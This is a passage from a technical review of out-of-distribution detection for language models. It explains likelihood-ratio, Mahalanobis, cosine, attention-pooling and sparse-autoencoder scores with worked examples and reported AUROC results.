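A detector could score a text by its highest token loss instead of its average. That would find a few odd tokens in a long text, but it would also flag ordinary texts that contain a rare surname or a serial number. Averaging over short windows is a compromise, although someone has to choose the window length. No way of combining the token losses suits every kind of anomaly, because a change of topic affects most of a text while a false detail may affect only one word.

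Very low losses can also be a warning sign in text. If a message repeats the same sentence fifty times, the model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly, and perplexity falls. A threshold that flags only high perplexity would treat the message as normal. A two-sided test like the one for images could flag it, but would also flag standard legal notices and famous quotations.

### The likelihood ratio

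Some texts have a high loss because they are hard to predict, whether or not they belong to the reference set. A dense contract is harder to predict than a simple recipe, even for a model trained on many contracts. The likelihood ratio corrects for this by comparing a text's likelihood under a pretrained base model with its likelihood under a copy of that model fine-tuned on the reference set.

Suppose a text x comes either from a normal source with distribution p_in or from an OOD source with distribution p_out, and both distributions are known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) is then the best possible score, in that no other score has a higher recall at the same false positive rate. In practice, nobody knows p_out, since OOD texts could be almost anything.

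A detector that uses likelihood alone in effect assumes that p_out is uniform. Its OOD texts would look like the output of a monkey at a typewriter, whereas the odd texts that a chatbot receives are mostly meaningful language. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the base model's distribution, p_base, in place of p_out, because it approximates human language in general. The fine-tuned model's distribution, p_ft, takes the place of p_in. This gives the score

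S(x) = p_base(x) / p_ft(x)

Taking logarithms makes it easier to compute. If the text has T tokens, and L_base and L_ft are the two models' average losses on it, then

log S(x) = T × (L_ft − L_base)

The score is negative if fine-tuning made the text easier to predict and positive if fine-tuning made it harder. Suppose that each average loss is the sum of a general difficulty G, which is the same for both models, and a part that depends on how well the model knows the domain. Then L_base = G + B and L_ft = G + F, so G cancels in the difference L_ft − L_base = F − B. Rare names and complicated sentences raise both losses by similar amounts, so they have little effect on the score. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because fine-tuning can also change how well a model predicts names or long sentences.

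Consider a model fine-tuned on legal documents and two texts of 100 tokens each. The losses here are invented for illustration:

| Text | Base loss | Fine-tuned loss | Fine-tuned perplexity | log S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.0 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 100 × (2.4 − 3.0) = −60 |
| Recipe | 2.0 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 100 × (2.2 − 2.0) = +20 |

The contract has higher perplexity than the recipe, even though the model was fine-tuned on legal documents. The likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and original models ranks them correctly, because fine-tuning lowered the loss on the contract and raised it on the recipe.

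The ratio still depends on length, but less harmfully. A longer normal text has more tokens on which the fine-tuned model does better, so its score is usually more negative, as it should be. Dilution remains a problem. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.5 on each of 195 ordinary tokens and raises it by 5 on each of five odd ones. The score is −97.5 + 25 = −72.5, which is still clearly on the normal side. If the five tokens are equally improbable under both models, as a random typing error might be, they add nothing to the score.

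### How well the ratio works

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with two sizes of Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with Mistral 7B, another open model. They fine-tuned each model only on normal texts, without class labels. The AUROCs for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

| Normal texts | OOD texts | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | Film-review extracts (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
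| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for testing inference (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Requests it does not cover | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Five types of request (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| 150 types of request (CLINC150) | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages (SMS) | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
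| Ordinary emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The perfect results on newsgroup posts are less impressive than they look. Length alone almost separates the posts from the film-review extracts, and the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, applied to a smaller language model, had already reached an AUROC of 0.981 on that pair. The full film reviews are a harder test, because likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.755 on them, whereas on the extracts it would have reached 0.992 with the score reversed. The softmax baseline still had an AUROC of 0.961 on the full reviews.

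The requests to assistants are near-OOD and more informative. The ratio beat likelihood alone on all three datasets and also beat the other methods that used no class labels. On CLINC150, however, a distance-based method that used the labels of the 150 request types had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.917 for the ratio. Labels may help more when there are many categories, since they mark where one type of request ends and another begins. On SNIPS, which had only five normal types, the ratio did slightly better than the method with labels.

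The ratio's main assumption fails on spam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that likelihood alone did better than the ratio on text messages because spammers misspell words to evade filters. Misspelt words are improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels the feature that distinguishes spam. Length may also have contributed, since spam in this collection tends to be longer than ordinary messages, which raises its total loss. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports that a different score, based on activations, had an AUROC of 0.919 on the same collection but only 0.530 on messages of similar length. Nobody has yet reported the same check for the likelihood scores.

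When spam examples were available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them and used it in place of the base model. The AUROC on text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. This fits the theory, because the second copy is a much better estimate of p_out. But this detector needs examples of spam, so it is closer to an ordinary spam classifier than to a detector of unforeseen inputs.

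Short questions caused a more serious failure. MetaMath is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve maths problems. The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 for telling maths problems from BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore included the model's answer in the score. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated what percentage of states have one and concluded, "The answer is: 30". Such answers are often easier to recognize as unusual than the questions.

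However, the best part of the exchange to score depended on the model. For MetaMath, the ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC on BoolQ to 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same variant had an AUROC of only 0.13 on BoolQ, while scoring the answer without the question gave 0.89. Scoring the answer without the question was the only variant that stayed above 0.5 throughout, so it is the safest choice on this evidence. But users need examples of OOD questions to discover that a variant ranks them backwards.

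An earlier study by Jin and colleagues computed the ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found that it did worse than a rival method. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models, which is plausible because a base model with broader training should represent OOD texts better. But moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly changed the results on the assistant requests, and it lowered the AUROC on text-message spam from 0.866 to 0.810. Size may matter up to a point, or other differences between the studies may explain the improvement. Later tests have compared the ratio with SAE scores.

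### What each score requires

The scores differ in how much access to a model they need and in whether they need class labels:

| Score | What the tester needs | Class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability or entropy | Output probabilities of a classifier | Yes |
| Logit energy | Logits of a classifier | Yes |
| Perplexity | Probability of every token in the text | No |
| Typicality test | The same, plus the average loss on a reference set | No |
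| Likelihood ratio | Probability of every token from a base model and from a copy fine-tuned on the reference set | No |

The three classifier scores can be used with language models only for tasks with a fixed list of answers. Perplexity can be computed for any language model whose token probabilities are accessible, but for a broadly pretrained model it mostly reflects how predictable a text is. It can pick out garbled text or a rare language, but a fluent request outside a bank's service may get a normal score. Fine-tuning on the bank's own requests makes those requests the reference set for the score. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on in-distribution data can improve OOD detection in language models.

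The likelihood ratio makes the best use of a large model's broad training. Because the base model has learned from many kinds of text, it is hard to say what is OOD for it, but it is also a reasonable stand-in for everything outside the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues object that the method requires a lot of computation and assumes that the base model covers all anomalies. It takes roughly as much computation as running two models on every text. The second objection is more fundamental, and the misspelt spam is an example of it.

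The ratio is also harder to interpret for a general-purpose chatbot than for a model fine-tuned on legal documents. Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to reproduce a collection of texts. The chatbot's probabilities then no longer estimate how common a text is in any particular dataset. Comparing them with the base model's probabilities would show how the later training changed them, which may have little to do with whether a user's request is unusual.

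A deployer can avoid this problem by using a separate pair of models for detection. For example, even if the Kenyan news service's chatbot runs on a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden, the service could fine-tune a small open model on its readers' questions and keep the original for comparison. The ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a new question would indicate whether it resembles those the service normally receives.

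## Scoring by distance between activations

Distance-based scores use a model's activations instead of its output probabilities. The detector runs the reference texts through the model, records one vector for each, and scores a new text by how far its vector is from theirs. This assumes that OOD texts end up far from the reference set, but critics argue that such a distance measures something other than whether an input is OOD. The results also depend on the distance measure, the layer, and the method of combining token vectors into one.

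### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the reference vectors have mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3, because (3, 0) is one standard deviation away and (0, 3) is three.

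For a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector z is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In the example, Σ⁻¹ divides the first squared coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, which gives 9/9 = 1 and 9/1 = 9. If the coordinates are correlated, rotating the axes can make them uncorrelated. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared deviations along the new axes, each divided by the variance in its direction. A small deviation can therefore add a lot to the distance if the variance in its direction is low. A deviation of 0.3 in a direction with variance 0.01 adds 9 to the squared distance, as much as a deviation of 9 in a direction with variance 9.

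Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into an OOD score for image classifiers. They assumed that the activations of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance Σ that all classes share. Apart from a constant, the log-density of z under class c is then −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), which expands to

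−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to the exponential of this expression times the frequency of the class. The first term is the same for every class, so scaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels it. The remaining terms are a linear function of z for each class, so the probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier.

The term that cancels helps explain how a classifier can be confident about strange inputs. It becomes very large when z is far out in any direction, but it has no effect on the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues keep it by scoring with the density itself, which amounts to the squared distance from the nearest class mean:

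s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but a network with a softmax can have activations that are not Gaussian. As indirect support for the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

In a test on images by Lee and colleagues, the plain Mahalanobis score did better than softmax confidence but worse than ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as OOD images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. Softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers, the Mahalanobis score 54.5%, and ODIN 86.6%. Either of two additions put the Mahalanobis score ahead of ODIN. Shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring raised the share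 detected to 92.3%, combining distances from several layers raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. The shift has no direct equivalent for text, because one cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the example has a second class of equal size and spread, with its mean at (12, 0). The point (6, 0) lies halfway between the class means, two standard deviations from each. A detector without labels would fit a single mean and covariance to all the vectors. That mean is (6, 0), so the point would get a distance of 0, the most normal score possible.

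Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, use both distances. They subtract the squared distance under the single overall Gaussian, d₀², from the squared distance to each class, d_c²:

s(x) = min_c [d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)]

This is a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, apart from a constant and a factor of 2, and the overall Gaussian plays the part of the base model. In the example, the overall variance is 45 in the first coordinate (9 within the classes plus 36 between them) and 1 in the second. Three points then score as follows:

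| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall mean | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (6, 0), between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 3), far out in the second coordinate | 9 | 9.8 | −0.8 |

The relative score is high for the point in the gap, but no higher for (0, 3) than for a class mean. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so its contribution cancels. This cancellation helps when such coordinates only add noise. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data, Ren and colleagues found that the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets. The other directions hardly separated them but made up much of the total distance. The relative score raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

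Because of this cancellation, the relative score can also miss OOD texts that differ from the reference set in ways that the classes do not differ from one another. A point at (0, 30), for example, would still score −0.8, although it is 30 standard deviations from anything in the reference set. The likelihood ratio similarly cancels the misspellings typical of spam.

For text, Ren and colleagues used BERT, a Google language model far smaller than today's chatbots. On the assistant requests of CLINC150, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 without fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the requests, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that normal and OOD requests share, which leaves little for the relative score to correct. The relative score also needs class labels, because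 with only one class, the two distances it subtracts are identical and every text scores 0.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine distance

A detector can avoid assuming any shape for the reference set by measuring the distance to individual reference vectors. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1, and then use the distance to the k-th nearest reference vector:

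s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd reference example. The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50. The method performed poorly when the vectors were not scaled to equal length.

Sun and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on the activations of each class, and the test rejected it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29.2% of OOD images, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score was more consistent, but the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five OOD datasets. Its average was worse because it failed badly on the other two, including a dataset of pictures of places, where it accepted 83.5% of the images.

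Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, or 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The vectors (3, 0) and (30, 0) have a cosine distance of 0, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a cosine distance of 1. A detector can score a text by its cosine distance to the most similar reference text. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so this score ranks texts in the same order as the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

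The methods need different amounts of data and storage. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer reference texts than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse, so the detector needs an adjustment such as adding a small constant to every variance. Nearest-neighbour and cosine scores can work with a handful of reference texts, but they require storing every reference vector and searching through them. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of vectors.

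### From BERT to LLaMA

Researchers first applied these distances to text with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design. Liu and colleagues, who tested how well large language models detect OOD text, report that Podolskiy and colleagues found in 2021 that the Gaussian assumption suited BERT's activations well and that the Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on requests to assistants. In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected far-OOD text almost perfectly without fine-tuning, and that detection gradually worsened as fine-tuning continued.

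Liu and colleagues reproduced the RoBERTa result. With newsgroup posts as the reference set and texts from other collections as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 on the pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The best figure they cite for a fine-tuned RoBERTa is 0.983. Far-OOD detection was therefore nearly solved before anyone tried a large model, at least on these datasets, so near-OOD texts are the more useful test.

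Their own study covered four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. For near-OOD detection they took the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, used half the request types in each domain as the reference set and treated the other half as OOD. They represented each request by the activation of its last token. The AUROCs were as follows:

| LLaMA model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
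|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| 30B, frozen | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65B, frozen | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Larger models detected OOD requests better, though on banking requests almost all the improvement came with the largest model. The difference in practice is bigger than it appears from the AUROCs. With cosine distance and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal travel requests, 73.8% of OOD requests passed as normal with the 7B model and 7.6% with the 65B model. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the normal requests improved detection about as much as switching to the frozen 65B model.

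LLaMA's OOD detection also depended on how it was fine-tuned. Detection stayed fairly stable during training when the model learned to write out the name of the class. When a classifier replaced its output layer, as was usual with BERT, the model overfitted more and detection was worse.

Both distances worked far better than classifier confidence on the frozen models. On far-OOD texts, their AUROCs were at least 0.990 at every model size, while those of the maximum softmax probability ranged from 0.441 to 0.939. Liu and colleagues explain that a model without fine-tuning often does not produce one of the class names, so the probabilities of those names carry little information.

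### Why cosine distance did well

Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the best of the scores they tested, but it and the Mahalanobis distance perform almost equally well when there are many reference texts. On the near-OOD requests, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better for the two smaller frozen models, and cosine distance did slightly better for the two larger ones.

Cosine distance clearly outperforms the Mahalanobis distance when there are very few examples. With one example of each banking request type for fine-tuning and one for fitting the detector, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.905, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.5, no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance fails here because a class's only example is also its mean, so every deviation is zero and there is no spread to measure. With five examples per type, the AUROCs were 0.962 for cosine distance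 and 0.863 for the Mahalanobis distance, and with ten they were 0.968 and 0.937. Cosine distance is therefore the better starting point for a deployer with only a few dozen sample requests.

They attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's activations being spread more evenly over different directions than those of older models. They measured this with the average cosine between pairs of texts, which is near 0 if the vectors point in all directions equally and 1 if they all point the same way. On CLINC150 it was 0.473 for LLaMA 7B and 0.999 for the large version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa's vectors are thus only about two or three degrees apart, so the differences in cosine distance are tiny.

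The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It fits the results for film reviews, where cosine distance on the frozen RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.919 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.971. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which removes the direction that all the vectors share. But with newsgroup posts as the reference set, both distances had an AUROC of 0.998. Cosine distance can evidently work even in a narrow cone, since a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, however small the differences between their scores. An average of 0.473 is also far from an even spread.

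LLaMA made finer distinctions than RoBERTa. In one test, the reference set was questions about a bank balance, and RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills as normal, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these but accepted "what is the balance on my bills". Reducing the precision of LLaMA 7B to 16 bits to save memory barely changed the AUROC of cosine distance on film reviews, but reducing it to 8 bits lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.960.

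### Frozen models without labels

Most chatbot operators have a log of past requests but no class labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested detectors for this situation in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fitted one mean and one covariance to all the reference vectors and left the language models frozen. The models were BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba.

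They compared this Mahalanobis score with a more elaborate detector of their own, ReSCOPED, which is related to the typicality test. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on the reference vectors. From this model it estimates how steeply the log-density rises or falls near a new vector and how strongly it curves there, and it computes the ratio

T(z) = (squared length of the gradient) / (curvature)

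For a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with variance 1 in each, the squared length of the gradient at distance r from the centre is r² and the curvature is 1,000. Samples lie on a thin shell where r² is about 1,000, so T is about 1 there and 0 at the centre. ReSCOPED flags a text if its T is rare among the reference texts, so it can detect vectors that are too close to the centre as well as those too far from it.

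The table lists the AUROCs. For CLINC150, the OOD texts are requests that fit none of the 150 types. For SST, a dataset of film reviews, the OOD texts come from other datasets.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
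| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve. The results support this for their two detectors, which were 0.175 apart on SST with the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.002 apart with the largest. The evidence that larger models detect better is less clear. On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose steadily with size. On SST, however, the 4B model did not beat BERT, a much older and smaller model, perhaps because far-OOD detection had little room to improve.

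They also say frozen models without labels rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and labels. This holds against the BERT baselines in their comparison, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.821 on CLINC150. But Ren and colleagues had already used labels to reach 0.920 with a frozen BERT and 0.979 with a fine-tuned one. The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the data, but the gap suggests labels still help when requests fall into many distinct types. An AUROC of 0.903 also leaves many errors, and the area under the precision-recall curve for OOD requests was only 0.683 for the 4B model.

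Both detectors add little delay. A chatbot computes a prompt's activations before it answers, so a detector can reuse them and stop a request before the model writes anything. With the 4B model, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on one Nvidia 4090 graphics card. The Mahalanobis score needs only a matrix multiplication and was about as accurate at that size, which makes it the better default. Feng and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis score as one part of their safety monitor.

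### What makes the Mahalanobis distance succeed or fail

The best evidence on why the same distance works for some models and not others comes from vision. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, fitted the class-conditional score to many pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the reference set. In their main comparison of 12 models, the share of OOD images that passed as normal, averaged over five datasets, ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. A model's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detector worked.

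The useful directions also differed between models. For some, a few high-variance directions were enough to separate normal from OOD images, while others needed nearly all the directions. One model gave its best results when the detector used mainly the lowest-variance directions. Ren and colleagues found that those directions mostly added noise on CIFAR-100, but discarding them is not always safe.

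Two properties of the reference vectors together predicted performance fairly well: the number of directions in which neighbouring vectors spread out, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Models with a lower product of these tended to detect OOD images better. Janiak and colleagues reason that if neighbouring vectors spread in many directions, an OOD image has more ways to stand out, so detection can work even when classes are less compact. A tester can measure both properties without any OOD examples.

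Vectors of very uneven length are another cause of failure. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that such vectors strongly violate the Gaussian assumption. They found that scaling every vector to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis score consistently across 44 image models. Janiak and colleagues generalized this by dividing each vector by a power of its length:

z → z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the vector does not change, and with β = 1 its length becomes 1. β is chosen separately for each model from the two properties of the reference vectors. The average share of OOD images that passed as normal fell from 37.2% with unchanged vectors to 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β. These gains are small compared with the differences between models. The rule for choosing β is also partly empirical, since it picks a turning point of the product that is a maximum for some models and a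 minimum for others.

Neither study tested language models, so it is uncertain whether the same properties matter for them. But scaling the vectors to equal length is easy to try on text, and cosine distance already ignores length.

### Choosing a layer

Each layer of a model produces different vectors, and the last layer's are not always the best for detecting OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of an image network often separated OOD images better than the final features did. A classifier's last layers keep the information that distinguishes its classes and may discard other signs that an input is unusual. In a language model, the last layers prepare to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the topic of the whole text.

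Combining the layers avoids having to choose one. Lee and colleagues computed a distance at each layer and took a weighted sum, with weights they learned from validation examples. But *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) points out that finding the best weights requires OOD examples, which can bias the detector towards the kinds of OOD input in the validation set. The paper therefore left this step out of its experiments.

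Using more layers does not always help either. For frozen BERT on CLINC150, Barkley and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.767 for a method that used 12 Mahalanobis features and 0.791 for a single distance computed from one vector per text. The two methods may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that one layer is enough, but it shows that a simple detector can be competitive. A deployer with no OOD examples can start with one late layer.

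### Combining tokens into one vector

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer, but the distances above require a single vector per text. BERT and RoBERTa have a special token whose activation can represent the whole text. In LLaMA and Qwen3, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. However, that activation also depends heavily on how the text ends. Liu and colleagues used the last token's activation, while Barkley and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens.

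Averaging token vectors can hide a few odd tokens among many ordinary ones, as average loss does. It also makes short texts look stranger. If the token vectors in a text were independent, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so the average would vary far more for a five-token request than for a long letter. Real token vectors are not independent, but a detector fitted on long texts may still flag short ones merely for being short. When Barkley and colleagues scored a request token by token as it came in, the first few scores were unstable for a similar reason.

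Hofmann and colleagues use a toy example to show that averaging over tokens can hide all difference between two groups of texts. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text's average is close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the groups, even though their tokens never overlap.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w, and for each direction, AP-OOD gives token z_s a weight proportional to exp(β w·z_s). This β is unrelated to the one for vector lengths. A larger β puts more weight on tokens whose vectors point along w, while β = 0 weights all tokens equally, which gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

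In the toy example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a normal text have products w·z of 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average of the products is about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a product of 0, so the average is 0. The pooled reference texts also have an average of about 1.93. The squared difference from the reference average is therefore about 0 for a normal text and about 3.7 for an OOD text.

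AP-OOD learns its directions from the reference texts while the language model stays frozen. It searches for directions along which normal texts differ little from the pooled reference set, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a summarizer trained on BBC articles, on an English–French translator, and on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, served as the reference set. The average AUROCs were as follows:

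| Score | Summarizer | Translator | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.723 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.804 | 0.710 | 0.653 |
| Mahalanobis, plain average | 0.884 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.748 | 0.867 |

Perplexity here is measured on the model's output for the summarizer and the translator, and on the input text for Pythia. The other scores use the activations of the input.

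The improvement was greatest for the summarizer. With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, 92.2% of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* passed as normal under the Mahalanobis score, but only 12.9% under AP-OOD. The weighting appears to explain the improvement, because setting β to 0 made the average results much worse. The translator remained difficult for every method. Hofmann and colleagues chose AP-OOD's settings using a separate collection of outlier texts, even where they call the method unsupervised, so someone deploying it without such texts might get weaker results.

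AP-OOD takes 6.6 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis score. But the summarizer took 28 milliseconds to read the same batch and about 35 seconds to write its summaries, so either detector would save time by stopping even a few bad requests. AP-OOD's flags were no easier to explain. When Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens received the most weight, they could rarely trace a high score to particular words.

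The Pythia results are the most relevant to large language models because their reference set is a broad pretraining corpus, the Pile, instead of data from a narrow task. The Mahalanobis score did worse than perplexity on average in these tests. Its AUROC for posts from the web forum 4chan was 0.353, which means it usually rated them as more normal than text from the Pile. A single mean and covariance may describe the Pile's mixture of many kinds of text poorly, as with the two classes whose common mean lay in the gap between them. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might do better. But the strong results for LLaMA and Qwen3 all come from narrow reference sets, such as banking requests or film reviews, so they do not show that the Mahalanobis distance can detect text unlike a model's whole pretraining corpus.

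## Scoring with sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret language models, because many features in an SAE's dictionary respond to a recognizable concept, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency. An OOD detector can use the same features to score a text.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

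z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of the matrix D is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of one feature. The approximation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates. For example, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features on Llama 3.1 8B activations with 4,096 coordinates.

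Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize a loss over many activations, while the language model stays fixed:

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active features (the feature count, or L0) would be more direct, but this number changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to minimize by gradual adjustment.

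A toy example shows why an unfamiliar activation may need more features or come out badly. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the SAE has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For each activation, the table gives the combination with the smallest error and, where several have the same error, the smallest total strength:

| Activation | Best combination | Active features | Squared error |
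|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1.75 × (1, 0) + 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 1 × (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |

The dictionary has a feature that points along (3, 4), probably because similar activations were common in training. It has none along (4, 3), so the SAE has to combine two features. The SAE cannot rebuild (−2, 1), because strengths cannot be negative and no feature has a negative first coordinate. A real encoder also computes the strengths in a single step, so it may miss the best combination for an activation unlike those in its training data.

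Suresh and colleagues describe both effects in terms of information. An input that needs many features and still has a large error takes many bits to describe, which suggests it is unlikely under the training distribution. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the training activations. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out, this does not guarantee how features behave on other data. In the toy example, an OOD text with the activation (6, 8) would look normal.

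### The SAE energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine both effects in the SAE energy score, which is unrelated to the logit energy of classifiers. For one token with activation x, the score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which feature i is active. The first term is therefore larger when the SAE reconstructs a token worse than usual. The second term multiplies the strength of each active feature by a weight that depends on how rare the feature is:

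| How often the feature is active | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −2.2 |

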